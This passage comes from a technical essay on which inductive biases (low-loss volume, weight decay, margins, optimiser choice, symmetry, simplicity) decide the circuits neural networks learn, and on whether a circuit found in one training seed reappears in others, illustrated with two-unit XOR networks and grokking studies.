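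The data can still affect the choice between the two XOR networks. Only network A has to satisfy a constraint on the input (1,1), because both of network B's units are off there. Doubling the share of (1,1) in the training data leaves λ at 3/2 for A and 1 for B, but multiplies the odds in favour of B by √2.

The LLC estimates can change even when λ doesn't, because the sampler explores a region of finite size. In the one-weight example, an ideal sampler would return ½ × nβa/(nβa + γ), where γ is the strength of the pull towards the trained weight. This depends on the steepness a unless nβa is much larger than γ. Wang and Murfet used nβ = 100 and γ = 500, so their estimates may partly reflect steepness. Real networks also don't reach exactly zero loss, so other effects are possible. We think it's safer to interpret the experiment as evidence about the low-loss volume at a finite tolerance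 than as evidence about the exponent λ.

### Explanations that don't need volume

The type of string used in training may also affect which feature is easiest to learn. An almost-equal string has nearly equal counts, but its running count is below zero for much of its length, which never happens in an accepted string. A network can reject such a string more easily by detecting the negative running count than by counting exactly, and detecting negative counts is a large part of the nesting rule. In an almost-nested string, the running count stays at or above zero until the last two brackets, so detecting negative counts helps much less, and the network has to get the final count right. A network that does this labels every training string correctly, so nothing in training requires it to learn about order.

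This account is our conjecture, but it predicts both shifts without using the LLC. Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis (2024) explain a similar result in much the same way in *Sometimes I am a Tree*. They trained transformers to turn statements into questions, using sentences that fit both a rule based on word order and one based on grammatical structure. They also trained them to copy other sentences. When none of the copied sentences had a clause inside the subject (as in "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move"), all 50 seeds failed to learn the grammatical rule. When all of the copied sentences had one, most seeds learned the rule. Qin and colleagues argue that such clauses make it inefficient to predict a verb from the nearest words.

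Both kinds of explanation could be right, since examples that make a rule harder to learn may also shrink the low-loss volume around it. The experiment can't separate them, because Wang and Murfet changed the data and the measured LLC together. The previous section's doubts about how closely SGD follows the Bayesian posterior also apply here.

The bracket networks are also tiny, with about 100,000 to 150,000 parameters. In *Patterning in Practice*, Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026) applied susceptibility-based reweighting to a model with 9 billion parameters that scores chatbot answers. Its accuracy rose from 42.4% to 56.6% on comparisons where the worse answer had the more elaborate style. This suggests that the reweighting method can work at a much larger scale, but the experiment targeted benchmark losses instead of the LLC, so it doesn't show whether low-loss volume determines which algorithm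 large models learn.

A better test would use strings for which the two explanations predict different results. For example, one could look for strings that make dips below zero an easier clue but shrink the low-loss volume around nesting solutions more than around equal-count ones. If networks trained on more of these strings learned equal-count more often, that would be much stronger evidence that volume drives the choice.

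## Fourth check: which solutions training prefers

The bracket experiment did not show whether low-loss volume or ease of learning decided which rule the networks learned. Several other features of training favour some solutions over others that fit the data equally well. Researchers call these preferences inductive biases. Each has its own mechanism and conditions, and they don't always favour the same solution.

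### Weight decay and the two XOR networks

Weight decay adds a penalty for large weights, so training minimises

L(w) + (μ/2)‖w‖²

where ‖w‖² is the sum of the squared weights and μ sets the strength of the penalty. If two solutions have equal loss, the penalty favours the one with the smaller norm ‖w‖. For networks A and B, we can calculate the sum unit by unit.

| Unit | Incoming weights and bias, squared | Outgoing weight, squared | Total as written | Lowest total after rescaling |
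|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: relu(a + b) | 2 | 1 | 3 | 2.83 |
| A: −2 relu(a + b − 1) | 3 | 4 | 7 | 6.93 |
| B: relu(a − b) | 2 | 1 | 3 | 2.83 |
| B: relu(b − a) | 2 | 1 | 3 | 2.83 |

As written, A's total is 10 and B's is 6, but rescaling the units lowers both without changing the outputs. If the incoming part of a unit's total is p and the outgoing part is q, rescaling by c gives c²p + q/c², which reaches its minimum of 2√(pq) when the two parts are equal. *Parameter Symmetry Breaking and Restoration Determines the Hierarchical Learning in AI Systems* (Ziyin, Xu and colleagues, 2025) lists this balance as the symmetric state of a ReLU unit. After rescaling, the totals are about 9.8 for A and 5.7 for B, so weight decay favours B. Some training set-ups don't penalise biases, but A's total would still be about 8.5, higher than B's.

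If we go through the possible patterns of active units, we find that network B has the smallest norm of any two-unit network that solves XOR without a constant at the output. Network A has the smallest norm among those that count how many inputs are on.

### Norm and the LLC can disagree

We saw earlier that B also has the lower LLC, because A must cancel its count exactly on the input (1,1). This cancellation also requires a unit with large weights, which raises A's norm, so the two measures agree here.

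But the norm describes a single point in weight space, while the LLC describes how the loss behaves around that point. Rescaling a ReLU unit changes the norm but not the LLC. Network D, which counts the inputs that are off, has the same LLC as A, but its squared norm is 11.8 after rescaling because its first unit needs a bias of 2.

The two measures can even rank solutions in opposite orders. Suppose two tanh units together compute tanh(x). The LLC is lower when each unit contributes half the output than when one unit produces all of it and the other has only zero weights, so low-loss volume favours the split solution. Weight decay favours the single-unit solution because its squared norm is 2, compared with 2.5 for the split solution.

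### How weight decay moves a network that already fits the data

*A Theoretical Framework for Grokking* (Boursier, Pesme and Dragomir, 2025) proves that training with very weak weight decay, of strength μ, has two phases. At first the weights move almost as they would without weight decay, until the loss stops falling. After a time of about 1/μ, they drift along the set of solutions they have reached, in the direction that shrinks their norm fastest.

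*The Geometry of Grokking* (2025) illustrates this with a three-weight model that should learn to add three numbers. Its only training example is 1 + 1 + 1 = 3, so any weights that sum to 3 fit perfectly. Suppose the weights start at (3, 0, −3). The loss pushes all three up equally, to (4, 1, −2), where the training error is zero but the model gives 4 for the input (1, 0, 0). Weight decay then moves the weights in a straight line to (1, 1, 1), the perfect fit with the smallest norm, where the model adds correctly.

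In this example, the drift ends in the same place from every starting point. In general, it can only reach solutions connected to the one that training found first. Boursier and colleagues show that it ends at Karush-Kuhn-Tucker (KKT) points, where no small permitted change reduces the norm to first order. There may be several such points, and their norms may differ greatly.

The proof requires a smooth loss, weights that stay bounded without weight decay, and a smooth set of solutions. This excludes ReLU networks and also classifiers that separate their training data perfectly, whose weights grow without limit. Boursier and colleagues still saw the same two phases in a small ReLU experiment.

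### Circuit efficiency

The two phases resemble grokking, in which a network fits its training examples early, does badly on new ones for a long time, and then suddenly improves. *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (Varma, Shah and colleagues, 2023) describes this as a competition between a memorising circuit, which stores the training answers, and a generalising circuit, which computes them by a rule. Both circuits raise the logit of the correct answer, the score that the network converts into a probability. The more efficient circuit is the one that produces the same logits with a smaller norm.

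On this account, grokking happens when the generalising circuit is more efficient but slower to learn. The memorising circuit forms first, and weight decay then shifts the norm towards the more efficient generalising circuit. Varma and colleagues simulated this with two fixed look-up tables whose strengths were trainable. The generalising table never grew if it was less efficient, and there was no delay before generalisation if the two tables learned at equal speed.

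A short calculation shows when the cheaper circuit takes over completely. Suppose that multiplying a circuit's weights by c multiplies its logits by c^κ. Let P_G and P_M be the norms that the generalising and memorising circuits need to produce a logit of 1. If the circuits use separate weights, and the generalising circuit supplies a share z of a total logit of 1, the squared norm is

z^(2/κ) P_G² + (1 − z)^(2/κ) P_M²

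When κ = 1, the solution with the lowest penalty uses both circuits. If P_M is twice P_G, for example, the generalising circuit supplies four fifths of the logit. When κ = 2, the penalty is linear in z, so the circuit with the lower penalty supplies the whole logit. Networks with one hidden layer, such as A and B, have κ = 2, because doubling all their weights multiplies the output by four.

A memorising circuit needs more norm for each new example, whereas a circuit that implements a rule needs the same norm however many examples it covers. Varma and colleagues therefore expected a critical dataset size at which the two circuits are equally efficient. They tested four predictions on small transformers that add two numbers modulo 113, giving the remainder after dividing the sum by 113.

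| Prediction | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| With more data, memorising needs a larger norm for the same logits and generalising does not | Networks trained on random labels, compared with networks that use the general rule | Confirmed, with wide variation between seeds |
| A network that has generalised will go back to memorising if it continues training on too few examples | Further training on subsets of the data | Test accuracy fell sharply below a certain subset size |
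| The strength of weight decay won't affect the final accuracy in that test | Several strengths | Curves almost identical |
| Near the critical size, a network may settle on a mixture | 200 runs with 1,500 to 2,050 of the 12,769 possible sums | At least 6 runs settled at middling accuracy |

The third prediction is the least obvious. It follows from the account because the critical size depends only on which circuit incurs the smaller penalty, and the strength of the penalty doesn't change which circuit that is.

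Varma and colleagues suspect that many circuits implement the same general rule with different efficiencies, and that the initial weights determine which one training finds. If so, someone repeating an experiment with a new seed could use efficiency to predict that the network will generalise, but not which version of the circuit it will use.

### What later work has changed

Weight decay isn't necessary for grokking. *When Data Falls Short* (2025) reports networks that grokked modular arithmetic without it and ended with larger norms than they started with. *Two Speeds of Learning* (2026) cites a similar result by Kumar and colleagues. So the norm doesn't have to fall for a network to grok. However, these results don't compare a memorising and a generalising circuit at equal logits, so the generalising circuit may still be more efficient. Varma and colleagues had already acknowledged grokking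 without weight decay and suggested that gradient descent has a bias similar to weight decay's.

Truong (2026), in *What Does the Weight Norm Control in Grokking?*, tested how the norm affects the length of the delay by holding it fixed while training small networks. Raising the norm by 15% made grokking take 3.4 times as long. But larger weights also produce larger logits, which make the network so confident on its training examples that little gradient remains. When Truong kept the larger norm but divided the logits by a constant to undo this effect, 83% of the extra delay disappeared in one version of the task and 89% in another. With squared error, the norm had about half the effect and acted through some other mechanism.

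*Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability* (2025) also emphasises logits, and argues that weight decay helps mainly by preventing rounding errors and by stopping the network from lowering its loss just by scaling up its logits. *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?* (2025) instead emphasises the size of each training step relative to the weights. In its experiments, networks whose weights were repeatedly rescaled to their original norm generalised quickly and on every seed.

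Some evidence still links grokking to a particular norm. *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking* (2026) found similar norms at the moment of grokking in five networks of equal width. *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale* (2026) found that this norm varied by only a few percent under fixed settings, but fell from 63 to 49 as weight decay rose from 0.3 to 3. No single threshold therefore applies to every training set-up.

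Most of these results concern when a network generalises, but we want to know which circuit it ends up with. The tests with reduced datasets are more relevant because they show that changing only the amount of data can replace one circuit with the other. The strength of weight decay can also matter when training time is limited or the penalty is too strong. *Grokking Is Conditional and Fragile* (2026) trained networks with about 12,000 parameters on addition modulo 10, using ten seeds per setting. Without weight decay, 20% of the networks grokked, compared with 90% at a strength of 0.1 and none at a strength of 1.

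### Margins and the choice of optimiser

Gradient descent can favour small norms even without weight decay. Consider a classifier whose output f(w; x) should be positive for one class and negative for the other, and let y be 1 or −1 accordingly. Lyu and Li (2019), in *Gradient Descent Maximizes the Margin of Homogeneous Neural Networks*, study networks where multiplying all the weights by c multiplies the output by c^k. They define the normalised margin as

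ρ(w) = min over examples of y f(w; x) / ‖w‖^k

Once the network classifies every example correctly, scaling up its weights always lowers the loss further. With an exponential loss, the total is roughly exp(−ρ‖w‖^k), so a solution with a larger ρ has a much lower loss at the same norm, or a smaller norm at the same loss. Lyu and Li prove that a smoothed version of ρ never decreases from this stage onwards, and that the direction of the weights approaches KKT points of the margin-maximisation problem.

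The theorem covers the usual classification losses, but it requires perfect training accuracy and either infinitesimal steps or a smooth network with small steps. It doesn't apply to networks A and B when we train them with squared error, because their outputs have fixed targets. The effect is also slow. In an experiment on handwritten digits with a constant learning rate, the normalised margin reached only about 0.00018 after 10,000 passes through the data. A schedule that raised the learning rate as the loss fell brought it to about 0.0012.

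Changing the optimiser changes which margin grows. *The Implicit Bias of Adam and Muon on Smooth Homogeneous Neural Networks* (Gronich and Vardi, 2026) proves that Adam, a very common optimiser, favours a large margin relative to the largest single weight instead of the sum of squared weights. Muon, a newer optimiser that updates each weight matrix as a whole, favours a large margin relative to the most that any weight matrix can stretch a vector. The proofs assume that the learning rate falls and the weights settle on a direction, and the proof for Adam omits a small constant normally added for stability.

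Suppose a linear classifier has one training example, x = (2, 1), in the positive class, and must output 1 for it. The weights with the smallest sum of squares are (0.4, 0.2), which give the stronger input more weight. Minimizing the largest weight instead gives (⅓, ⅓), which weights both inputs equally. If the two inputs were features inside a larger network, Adam, which favors a small maximum weight, would make more use of the weaker feature than a method that favors a small sum of squares.

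In *Grokking Can Be Steered*, Sager, Vilimelis Aceituno and colleagues (2026) tested how the training method affects circuits in networks that learned addition modulo 31 and had 256 units in the first hidden layer. Every method that led to grokking produced the same general algorithm, which represents numbers as angles and adds them, but the number of units involved varied. With Adam and weight decay, the layer had an effective count of about 154 units, calculated from how evenly the outgoing weights were spread. Scaling every unit's gradient to the same size before passing it to Adam raised the count to 254.

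In the standard set-up, the training code adds the weight-decay term to the gradient before Adam rescales the result. For a unit with a small gradient, weight decay makes up most of each step, so the unit shrinks until it hardly affects the output. Equalising the gradients prevented this, and the circuit spread from 60% of the layer to nearly all of it. Test accuracy fell from 99.8% to 97.6%, but the training loss, norm and margin changed by at most a few percent, too little to reveal the spread.

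Sager and colleagues found that circuit size varied little between seeds, so a researcher who uses the same training method can expect roughly the same number of units to take part in the circuit. Changing only the optimiser may spread the same algorithm across many more units.

### Solutions that training can't leave

A mirror symmetry is a reflection of the weights that leaves the loss unchanged. Swapping two hidden units is one example, and it leaves the weights themselves unchanged only when the two units are identical. Ziyin (2024), in *Symmetry Induces Structure and Constraint of Learning*, proves that the gradient at symmetric weights never points away from the symmetry. Identical units therefore receive identical updates and stay identical, so the network behaves as if it had one fewer unit. Ziyin also proves that strong enough weight decay makes every minimum symmetric, provided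 the loss doesn't curve downwards too steeply.

We can calculate the threshold in a simple case. Suppose a unit contributes the product uv and its ideal contribution is t > 0. Training minimises ½(uv − t)² + (μ/2)(u² + v²). For a given product, the penalty is smallest when u and v are equal in size, where it is μ|uv|. The best contribution is then t − μ if t exceeds μ, and zero otherwise. Weight decay therefore shrinks the contributions of more useful units and removes weakly useful units entirely.

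Gradient noise can do the same without weight decay. Let s measure how far the weights are from a symmetric state. Suppose half of the batches multiply s by 1 − 0.9η and the other half by 1 + 1.1η, where η is the learning rate. The average gradient then pushes s away from zero, but whether s grows depends on η. With η = 0.1, one batch of each kind multiplies s by 0.91 × 1.11 ≈ 1.01, so s grows. With η = 0.3, the product is 0.73 × 1.33 ≈ 0.97, so s shrinks to zero. Ziyin gives a general approximation for the critical learning rate, which is about 0.2 in this example.

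Ziyin and colleagues argue that symmetry works as a kind of Occam's razor, keeping networks close to the complexity their task requires. It can also make them too simple. If the two hidden units of an XOR network become identical, they act as a single unit. We showed earlier that one ReLU unit can't bring the mean squared error below ¼, so gradient descent would then never reach A or B.

### Functions with short descriptions

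Even before training, random weights produce some functions much more often than others. *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2023) sampled 100 million weight settings of a ten-layer network and recorded the function each one computed on seven binary inputs. Functions whose list of outputs compresses well appeared far more often than others. If all 2¹²⁸ possible functions were equally likely, the sample would almost certainly contain no repeats.

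This doesn't guarantee that a typical random network computes a simple function, because there are many more complex functions than simple ones. As a rough model, suppose there are about 2^K functions with a description of K bits, each with probability proportional to 2^(−sK). Their total probability is proportional to 2^((1−s)K), so simple functions dominate if s is greater than 1, while complex ones dominate if s is less than 1, even though each simple function is still individually more likely. The paper found the second pattern in networks whose initial weights were very large.

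A bias towards short descriptions applies to functions, so it can't distinguish two algorithms that give the same output on every input. It could help choose between A and B, which differ inside the unit square, but not between A and D, which agree throughout it.

### What the architecture makes cheap

The norm an algorithm needs depends on the operations the architecture provides. Comparing two inputs takes two ReLU units, but one unit that squared its input would solve XOR by computing (a − b)².

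A small change, such as allowing a constant at the output, can also lower the squared norm a network needs to count its inputs. The network can then compute 1 − relu(a + b − 1) − relu(1 − a − b), which has a squared norm of about 7.9 after rescaling, compared with 9.8 for A. B's is still lower, at 5.7.

We therefore expect a circuit to replicate less reliably in a different architecture. In the bracket experiment, which rule weight decay favoured depended on the number of layers, so we can't rank the two rules by simplicity without specifying the network.

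### When preferences tie

Some solutions are exactly tied. If we code the XOR inputs as −1 and 1 instead of 0 and 1, changing the sign of both inputs leaves the correct answer the same and swaps counting the inputs that are on with counting those that are off. With this coding, the two solutions have equal norms and equal LLCs. Initial weights are as likely to be positive as negative, so training is equally likely to reach either solution. Which one a new run finds depends only on the seed, so no measure of simplicity could predict it.

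The random seed can also outweigh training's preference for one solution over another. A unit's outgoing weight grows in proportion to its incoming weights and vice versa, so small units grow roughly exponentially at first. Suppose the parts of the preferred solution start at 10⁻⁶ and grow at rate 2, while those of the other start at 10⁻² and grow at rate 1. The preferred solution would reach full size after about 6.9 units of time, but the other gets there after about 4.6. Once the other solution fits the data, the error that drove the preferred solution's growth is gone.

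The order of the examples can have a similar effect, because the first batches determine which parts get an early lead. This may be why data order mattered so much in the bracket experiment.

Width partly determines whether training can later replace an early solution with a better one. If a network with two hidden units learns A, it will stay there under weak weight decay, because no low-loss path leads to B and A already has the smallest norm of any counting solution. With two spare units, we can fade A out while fading B in, which keeps the loss at zero while the squared norm falls steadily from 9.8 to 5.7. The spare units must have some nonzero weights, though, because a unit whose weights are all zero never receives a gradient.

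Depth may make it harder for weight decay to move a network from a higher-norm solution to a lower-norm one. In our formula for two competing circuits, let κ = 3, P_M² = 2 and P_G² = 1. A network that only memorises has a squared norm of 2. Moving a tenth of the logit to the generalising circuit raises this to about 2.08, so the squared norm has to rise before it can fall to 1. Weight decay can therefore hold a network at the higher-norm solution, though real circuits can share weights, which would change this calculation.

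A solution that looks permanent may also be temporary. Some of Varma and colleagues' runs stayed at middling accuracy for millions of passes through the data before generalising perfectly. Two networks that differ only in seed could therefore have different circuits when training stops, even if longer training would lead both to the same one.

### The case against a general simplicity bias

Even if all these preferences led training to the simplest solution, that solution might not be the correct one. Shortcut features are the clearest example. When a small box in each photograph indicated its class, the image classifiers learned to use the box. Reading a box may well be simpler than recognising an animal, so the result is compatible with a simplicity bias. A circuit for recognising animals in one network might therefore be absent from another that has equal loss on the same data but relies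 on the box.

The first half is also doubtful, because measures of simplicity don't always agree. Norm and the LLC can rank solutions differently, and different optimisers increase different margins. Sager and colleagues also changed the size of a circuit while its norm and margin stayed almost the same.

Another objection is that generalisation may have little to do with the optimiser. The volume hypothesis holds that solutions that generalise well take up far more of weight space than others that fit the training data, so random sampling would usually find them too. *Sharp Minima Can Generalize* (2025) describes evidence from researchers who produced bad solutions by adding wrongly labelled examples to the training data, then compared their volumes with that of an ordinary solution. If the bad ones are much smaller, volume alone could explain why training never finds them. Many small regions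 can also add up to a large volume, so a good solution doesn't have to lie in a wide region.

Recent results suggest that gradient descent's advantage over randomly sampling weights depends on the network and the amount of data. Alexander, Ran-Milo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?*, studied a learner that draws random weights until they fit the training data. For simple settings, they prove that its generalisation worsens with network width and improves with depth, and that gradient descent generalises better in wide networks. Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026), in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, estimated how often random weights reach each combination of training and test accuracy in networks with binary weights. They found that the advantage of gradient-based learning over random sampling generally shrank as the training set grew.

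With plenty of data, the optimiser may matter less for whether a network generalises. It could still matter for replication, because these studies measured test accuracy, and two networks can have the same accuracy while using different circuits. One could test whether volume also determines the circuit by drawing random two-unit networks until many of them solve XOR, training others by gradient descent, and comparing how often each method produces A, B and D.

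## What the theories predict about which circuits should replicate

The four checks let us predict whether a circuit found in one trained network will reappear in networks trained from other seeds. We can test such a prediction by estimating the probability p that the circuit reappears. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) defines this probability for the features that sparse autoencoders find, and the definition works for circuits too. We train N + 1 networks that differ only in their seeds, choose one as the anchor, and count how many of the other N contain its circuit. If the seeds are independent, the count follows a binomial distribution with probability p, and the count divided by N estimates p. If N is 20 and all 20 networks contain the circuit, we can be 95% confident that p is above 86%, and if none do, that p is below 14%.

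The value of p depends on the level of detail, the architecture, the data and the training settings. The predictions below are for fixed values of these unless otherwise noted.

| Property of the circuit | Theory | Prediction | Test, and the result that would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which unit or direction carries a feature | Parameter symmetries | No match between seeds before alignment | Compare unaligned networks that share no weights. Against: they match much better than randomly relabelled copies |
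| A step that every low-loss solution needs | Limits on what the architecture can compute | Every seed has it | Look for the step with interchange interventions. Against: one network with equally low loss lacks it |
| A solution clearly cheaper than its rivals in norm or LLC | Weight decay and low-loss volume | Most seeds share it, if training can reach it | Calculate the costs, then count solutions across seeds. Against: most seeds keep a costlier solution although training could have reached the cheaper one |
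| One of several solutions that a symmetry of the task exchanges | Exact ties in norm and LLC | Seeds divide evenly, as if by lot | Count solutions across many seeds. Against: a lasting uneven split |
| One of several solutions with nearly equal costs | Small differences in loss, volume or norm | Seeds form groups, and small changes of data or settings shift the split | Retrain after a change that reverses the calculated ranking. Against: the split stays the same |
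| Redundant parts that perform one step | Degeneracy and spare width | Their number and location vary, but the step persists | Find the smallest sufficient set of parts in each seed. Against: the same number and place every time, or a missing step |
| A solution's rank in a new architecture | Costs depend on the available operations | The ranking can reverse | Calculate the ranking in both architectures. Against: seeds still follow the old ranking after a calculated reversal |

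### Labels and directions

Training from random initial weights is no more likely to put a feature in one unit than in another, so a unit's number in one network should not predict which feature the same-numbered unit holds in a second, unless something ties the two networks' numbering together. McCann tested this with steering vectors, which are directions that a researcher adds to a network's activations to change its behaviour. In the bracket models that shared fixed output weights, the direction for nesting depth worked in other networks without any alignment. The Pythia models shared no weights, and three directions taken from one of them changed the other models' outputs 1.8 to 10 times as much as its own, which looks more like disruption than the intended effect. Networks fine-tuned from the same pretrained model are also an exception, because they start with the same numbering.

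The training method affects how much alignment two networks need before their representations match. *From Plato to Aristotle* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026) studies linear autoencoders, which compress an input x to Ex and reconstruct it as WEx. No nonlinearity separates E from W, so two runs can stretch the compressed inputs differently without changing the output. Gradient descent with infinitesimal steps keeps EEᵀ − WᵀW at its initial value, so the stretching depends on the seed however much data there is. With weight decay, the stretching no longer depends on the seed, and runs differ only by rotations, which preserve the distances between compressed inputs. In the paper's experiments without weight decay, these distances did not match in any of the 48 pairs of runs at any finite sample size, even after rescaling. With weight decay, they matched reliably from 4,096 examples upwards.

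The same argument applies to an attention head's query and key matrices. Given enough time, weight decay should reduce the freedom between them from any invertible matrix to a rotation.

### Steps that every solution needs

A step should recur in every seed if no network of the same architecture can reach the loss without it. One counterexample refutes the claim that a step is required, but no number of seeds can prove it, so a proof needs a mathematical argument. For XOR, we showed that a single ReLU unit can't get the mean squared error below ¼, so any network with two hidden units that does better must use both. Counting the inputs isn't required, since network B solves the task without it.

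Yamins and Nayebi (2026), in *Contravariance Theory*, prove a more general result. Suppose that, in two neighbouring layers, a linear map plus a constant converts one network's total inputs into the other's without losing information. Then every used ReLU unit in the first network has a counterpart in the second with the same total input, up to a scale factor. A unit is "used" if its total input is positive for some data and negative for others, and the next layer depends on its output. The matched share of a layer is at least m(ε) divided by the layer's width, where the required budget m(ε) is the smallest number of used units the layer needs for a loss of at most ε. Most units must therefore match when the task is hard and the layer is narrow. They also prove that for minimal solutions to hard enough tasks, a linear match at the output implies one at every earlier layer.

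XOR shows how much depends on these conditions. Network A's first unit never receives a negative input, so only its second unit is used. This makes m(ε) equal to 1 for any ε below ¼, which would guarantee a match for only half of a two-unit layer. Even this guarantee doesn't cover A and B, because A has the same hidden values for (0,1) and (1,0) while B has different ones, so no map can recover B's values from A's.

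A and D do meet the conditions. The theorem pairs A's second unit, whose total input is a + b − 1, with D's second unit, whose total input is 1 − a − b, using a scale factor of −1. These two units switch on for opposite inputs, so a unit-by-unit match in this sense doesn't guarantee that an intervention will have the same effect in both networks.

### Cheap solutions, ties and near ties

If one solution has a much lower norm or LLC than the others, we expect most seeds to share it, provided training can reach it and runs for long enough. Researchers should choose which measure to use before counting how many seeds reach each solution, because the most common solution will often rank first on at least one of the several available measures. Chughtai and colleagues stated their measure in advance, expecting networks to learn lower-dimensional features more often, and reported that they did not.

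If a symmetry of the task exchanges two solutions, and the data and initial weights respect the symmetry, each solution has a probability of exactly ½. With 100 seeds, the split would be more uneven than 60 to 40 about 3.5% of the time by chance. A network may also run several equivalent options in parallel and add up their outputs. If each network uses a random set of r out of k options, a given option appears in a fraction r/k of networks, and two networks share r²/k options on average. If each network used 5 of 56 options, about 61% of pairs would share none.

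When solutions are nearly tied, we can predict that different seeds will learn different ones, but usually not what share will learn each. We can still predict which way a change will shift those shares, as in the bracket experiment. Whether the seeds form cleanly separated groups depends partly on how heavily weight decay penalises mixing the solutions. Our earlier formula for two competing circuits implies that weight decay favours a mixture if logits grow more slowly than the square of the weights. If they grow faster, it favours a single circuit, so we expect cleaner groups.

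### Redundant parts

If one attention head can perform a step, two heads can often divide the work with the same result. The number of heads may then depend on the seed, but it can also depend on the data. Wang and Murfet trained small language models in which one or sometimes two heads continued repeated phrases. When they gave four times the weight to text that calls for this skill, often three heads did this.

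To compare such counts, we need a definition of circuit size. He and colleagues measure how often an interchange intervention on a set of parts changes the output as expected. The circuit size is the number of parts in the smallest set whose success rate exceeds a chosen threshold. If the best pair of heads succeeds 94.9% of the time in one network and 95.1% in another, a threshold of 95% gives the networks different circuit sizes although they hardly differ. The number of trials needed to certify that a set exceeds the threshold grows as the inverse square of the gap between its success rate and the threshold, so a gap of 0.01 takes about 100 times as many trials as a gap of 0.1. Comparing the best success rate at each circuit size is more informative than comparing the sizes alone.

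A circuit may also fail to replicate because of the method used to find it. *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) tested which features recur when only the autoencoder's seed changes. Features with many close neighbours recurred most, contrary to the expectation that isolated features would. This is possibly because a new autoencoder is likely to have some direction in a crowded region that is close enough to count as a match, even if it represents a different feature.

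The choice of inputs also affects which circuit a method finds. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) describes research in which different prompt templates for the same task led to different circuits. Before comparing two networks, we should therefore check how often the method finds the same circuit twice in one network.

### A worked judgement: will network A's circuit reappear?

Suppose we find A's circuit in a network with two ReLU units and no constant at the output, and we want to know whether a new seed will produce it. The network is small enough that we can list every way of reaching zero loss. As we saw earlier, a unit's total inputs at (0,0) and (1,1) add up to the same value as its total inputs at (0,1) and (1,0).

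If both outgoing weights are positive, both units must be off at (0,0) and (1,1). Each unit can then be on at only one of the other two inputs, which gives B's comparison. If one outgoing weight is negative, the unit with the positive weight must be on at both (0,1) and (1,0). It is therefore also on at (0,0) or (1,1), where the other unit has to cancel it. Cancelling at (1,1) gives A's family of solutions, and cancelling at (0,0) gives D's. No solution cancels at both, because the output of the unit with the positive weight would then be too small at (0,1) and (1,0). Two negative outgoing weights cannot produce a positive output.

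Some networks in A's family weight the inputs unequally. For example, relu(a + 2b) − relu(2a + 3b − 2) gives b more weight than a. It has the same circuit as A if we describe that circuit as "cancels at (1,1)", but not if we describe it as "counts the inputs that are on". A has the smallest norm in the family, so weight decay should make these variants less common.

Any count in the table is equally likely to be in either unit, and both units must take part. B has a lower norm and a lower LLC than A, which suggests that most seeds should produce B and that A's circuit would rarely replicate.

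However, some seeds can't reach B. Let v be a ReLU unit's outgoing weight and w the vector of its incoming weights and bias. Infinitesimal gradient steps keep v² − ‖w‖² constant, as in Shi and colleagues' autoencoders. If v² starts larger than ‖w‖², v can never reach zero, so its sign never changes. Weight decay shrinks the difference between v² and ‖w‖² but doesn't reverse it. If both units start with v² larger than ‖w‖² and the sign of each v is random, those signs determine which solutions the network can reach.

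| Initial signs of the outgoing weights | Share of seeds | Available solutions |
|---|---|---|
| Both positive | ¼ | B's family |
| One positive, one negative | ½ | A's and D's families |
| Both negative | ¼ | None |

If every run with an available solution finds one, a third of the successful networks will compare their inputs, and two thirds will cancel a count or do something close to it. This is the opposite of what we would expect from norm or the LLC. The actual shares could differ because some runs will get stuck, for example when a unit never switches on.

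Some of the cancelling networks will belong to A's family and the rest to D's. The LLC doesn't favour either family, but weight decay favours A's. If the inputs are coded as −1 and 1, the two families tie, so they should appear equally often.

Other settings make B more likely. If the outgoing weights start small, their signs can change during training. With ten hidden units and random signs, about 99% of seeds have at least two positive outgoing weights. The spare units also create low-loss paths from A to B. We therefore expect mostly B in wide networks trained for a long time with weight decay. Finding that the share of comparing networks stayed near a third would count against this prediction.

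A change of architecture can reverse the ranking. If a network adds its inputs together before the hidden layer, it can't compare them, so it has to use the count and B is impossible. Allowing a constant at the output makes the lower-norm counting network from the previous section available to seeds with two negative outgoing weights, but B still has the smaller norm.

How often we expect A's circuit to reappear therefore depends on the training set-up. In two-unit networks with large initial outgoing weights, we expect A's and D's families together to make up about two thirds of successful runs, so A's circuit has a reasonable chance of reappearing. In wide networks with weight decay, we expect A's circuit to be rare. A few hundred seeds in each setting would be enough to test both predictions.

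### Where the theories disagree or give no answer

Norm and the LLC give the same prediction for A and B, but not for the two tanh solutions from the previous section, where only weight decay favours the single active unit. Training with several strengths of weight decay could help show which matters more, because it changes the pressure towards a small norm but not the LLC of the loss without the penalty. If the single-unit solution became much more common as weight decay increased, that would be evidence that norm matters.

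A loss barrier between two solutions makes it hard for training to move from one to the other, but we can't use the paths between solutions to predict which one training will find first.

The largest gap is that we usually don't know the alternative solutions. Nobody can list every low-loss solution for a language model as we did for XOR, and the LLC of one solution is of little use without the LLCs of the others. Even in small networks, it can be hard to tell which algorithm a network implements. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* cites a study that listed every valid explanation of small networks trained on Boolean functions and found that the evidence often fit more than one.

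If we know nothing about the alternatives, we learn very little from a single network. If we start by treating every value of p as equally plausible, finding the circuit once raises our estimate of p from ½ to ⅔ but leaves a 5% chance that p is below 22%. We would usually learn more from training even a few more networks than from any of the theories.

When solutions tie, we might still be able to predict from the initial weights which one a particular seed will reach. Chughtai and colleagues suggest that these weights may contain early versions of the features a network will learn, which would let researchers predict them before training. In our XOR example with large outgoing weights, the initial signs narrow down the solution.

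### Predictions made before the evidence

Shi and colleagues tested some of these ideas, recording their predictions before running the experiments. The main predictions held in linear autoencoders, but several failed in image networks that didn't meet the theory's assumptions. For example, they predicted that without weight decay, runs would not reliably agree on which images were nearest neighbours, but with 250,000 training images, all 96 pairs of runs agreed.

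Wang and Murfet's predictions about bracket rules and Varma and colleagues' predictions about dataset size also came before the experiments that tested them. McCann set numerical thresholds before comparing the aligned networks. Yamins and Nayebi proved theorems, so the open question is how closely trained networks meet the theorems' conditions.

The other predictions, including the expected shares in the XOR example, are our own inferences from the four checks. The prediction about redundant parts depends most on existing evidence, because researchers had already found that the number of heads varies between seeds. Those findings can't test the prediction, but results from new networks could still refute it.

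## Tests on modular addition and group operations

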